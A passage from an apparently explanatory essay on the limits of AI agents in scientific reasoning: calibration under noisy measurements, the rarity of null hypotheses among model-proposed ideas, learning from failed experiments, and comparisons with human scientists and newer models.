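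The reading of 0.53 gives some reason to choose the closer prediction. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03, the reading raises the probability of the closer fault from 50% to 61%. But that change is too small to justify choosing a fault when "undetermined" is an available answer. In a related test, each model started with a working hypothesis and could keep it, change it or call the result uninformative. Noise led the models to switch hypotheses in 5 to 13 of 43 cases, depending on the model.

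This mistake reflects the third limit, poor knowledge of their own uncertainty, and it is serious in a laboratory because many experiments are inconclusive. An agent that reads each inconclusive result as weak support for something will change direction for no reason or stop before it has an answer. Ríos-García and colleagues worried that agents change their minds too rarely, but an agent that changed its mind more often would make this mistake more often.

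Once each hypothesis has a predicted result and the noise is known, a program could compare the predictions with the measurement using simple arithmetic. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models break the rules of probability when they answer without reasoning, but that modern reasoning models can do this kind of arithmetic exactly, updating correctly over ten or more pieces of data when the problem determines the right answer. The difficulty is getting the agent to set the problem up that way.

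### Hypotheses that models rarely propose

An agent has to think of a hypothesis before it can test one. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that 26 language models had generated from the scientists' own recent papers. Each model received a paper's background and central puzzle, but not its hypotheses. The scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea.

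The finding that bears most on evidence came from a program, separate from the ratings, that Bao and colleagues trained to recognise null hypotheses. These propose that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. The scientists' papers contained few of them, but every model, including two "deep research" agents that could search the web, proposed them even less often.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the models, which had to propose hypotheses without seeing any results. The scientists' hypotheses came from finished papers, so some scientists may have written "we expected no effect" after finding none. Bao and colleagues' explanation is still plausible, because journals prefer positive findings and many scientists never write up null results, so the published papers used to train a model contain far more reports of effects than of null results.

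*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about failed experiments, which laboratories rarely publish. It cites a 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues, who trained a machine-learning model on records that included unpublished failed attempts to make crystals. The model was better than experienced chemists at predicting the conditions for making new crystals. This suggests that a model can learn a lot from failed experiments when it has the records.

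Failing to propose null hypotheses is a separate problem from the three limits. A model could predict the effects of interventions well, weigh its sources carefully and judge its own uncertainty accurately, yet never suggest that a popular drug does nothing. This problem is also easier to fix than the other three, because a scaffold can require the model to propose a null hypothesis for every question.

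Asking another model to choose the best ideas would not be a good substitute for expert judgement. Bao and colleagues tried three models as judges, and none of their ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. The scientists weren't neutral, as they preferred ideas that resembled their own work and cared more about how probable an idea was than how novel it was.

### Would people or newer models do better?

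Human scientists also ignore evidence. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a pattern in a metal alloy that, according to the accepted theory, no crystal could produce. Other scientists were hostile to his finding for several years. The pattern came from atoms in an ordered arrangement that never repeats, and Shechtman won a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2011. Bisht and colleagues argue that a language model would probably have discarded the pattern as an error, but most experts did the same.

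None of the studies of agents measured how people would do on the same tasks, so nobody can say whether revising a hypothesis in 26% of runs is worse than a typical graduate student would do. Krishnan, one of Ríos-García's co-authors, told Science News that human scientists change their minds as needed, but his team's experiments didn't test this. Researchers could easily give chemistry students the ion and molecule tasks, have them think aloud, and label their reasoning in the same way.

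Comparing AI agents with individual scientists may matter less than comparing them with groups of scientists. Shechtman's critics couldn't stop other laboratories from repeating his experiment, and some of those laboratories had less to lose if the textbooks were wrong. Agents that run on the same model tend to share its mistakes, so adding more of them is a poor replacement for independent colleagues.

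Newer models are likely to fix some of these failures. Ríos-García and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and Gogleva and colleagues' best model, Opus 4.6, is several versions old. In the artificial gene networks, diagnosis improved from 7.5% for GPT-4o to 55% for Opus 4.6, and nothing suggests that 55% is the limit.

A model that remembers more answers has less need to look at the data. In Zhang and Li's tests, which included newer models such as Opus 5.5, the least accurate model, Haiku 4.5, was the most likely to follow reversed evidence. But when they hid the gene names, Opus 5.5 followed the reversed evidence in all 30 runs, compared with 83% of runs for Haiku.
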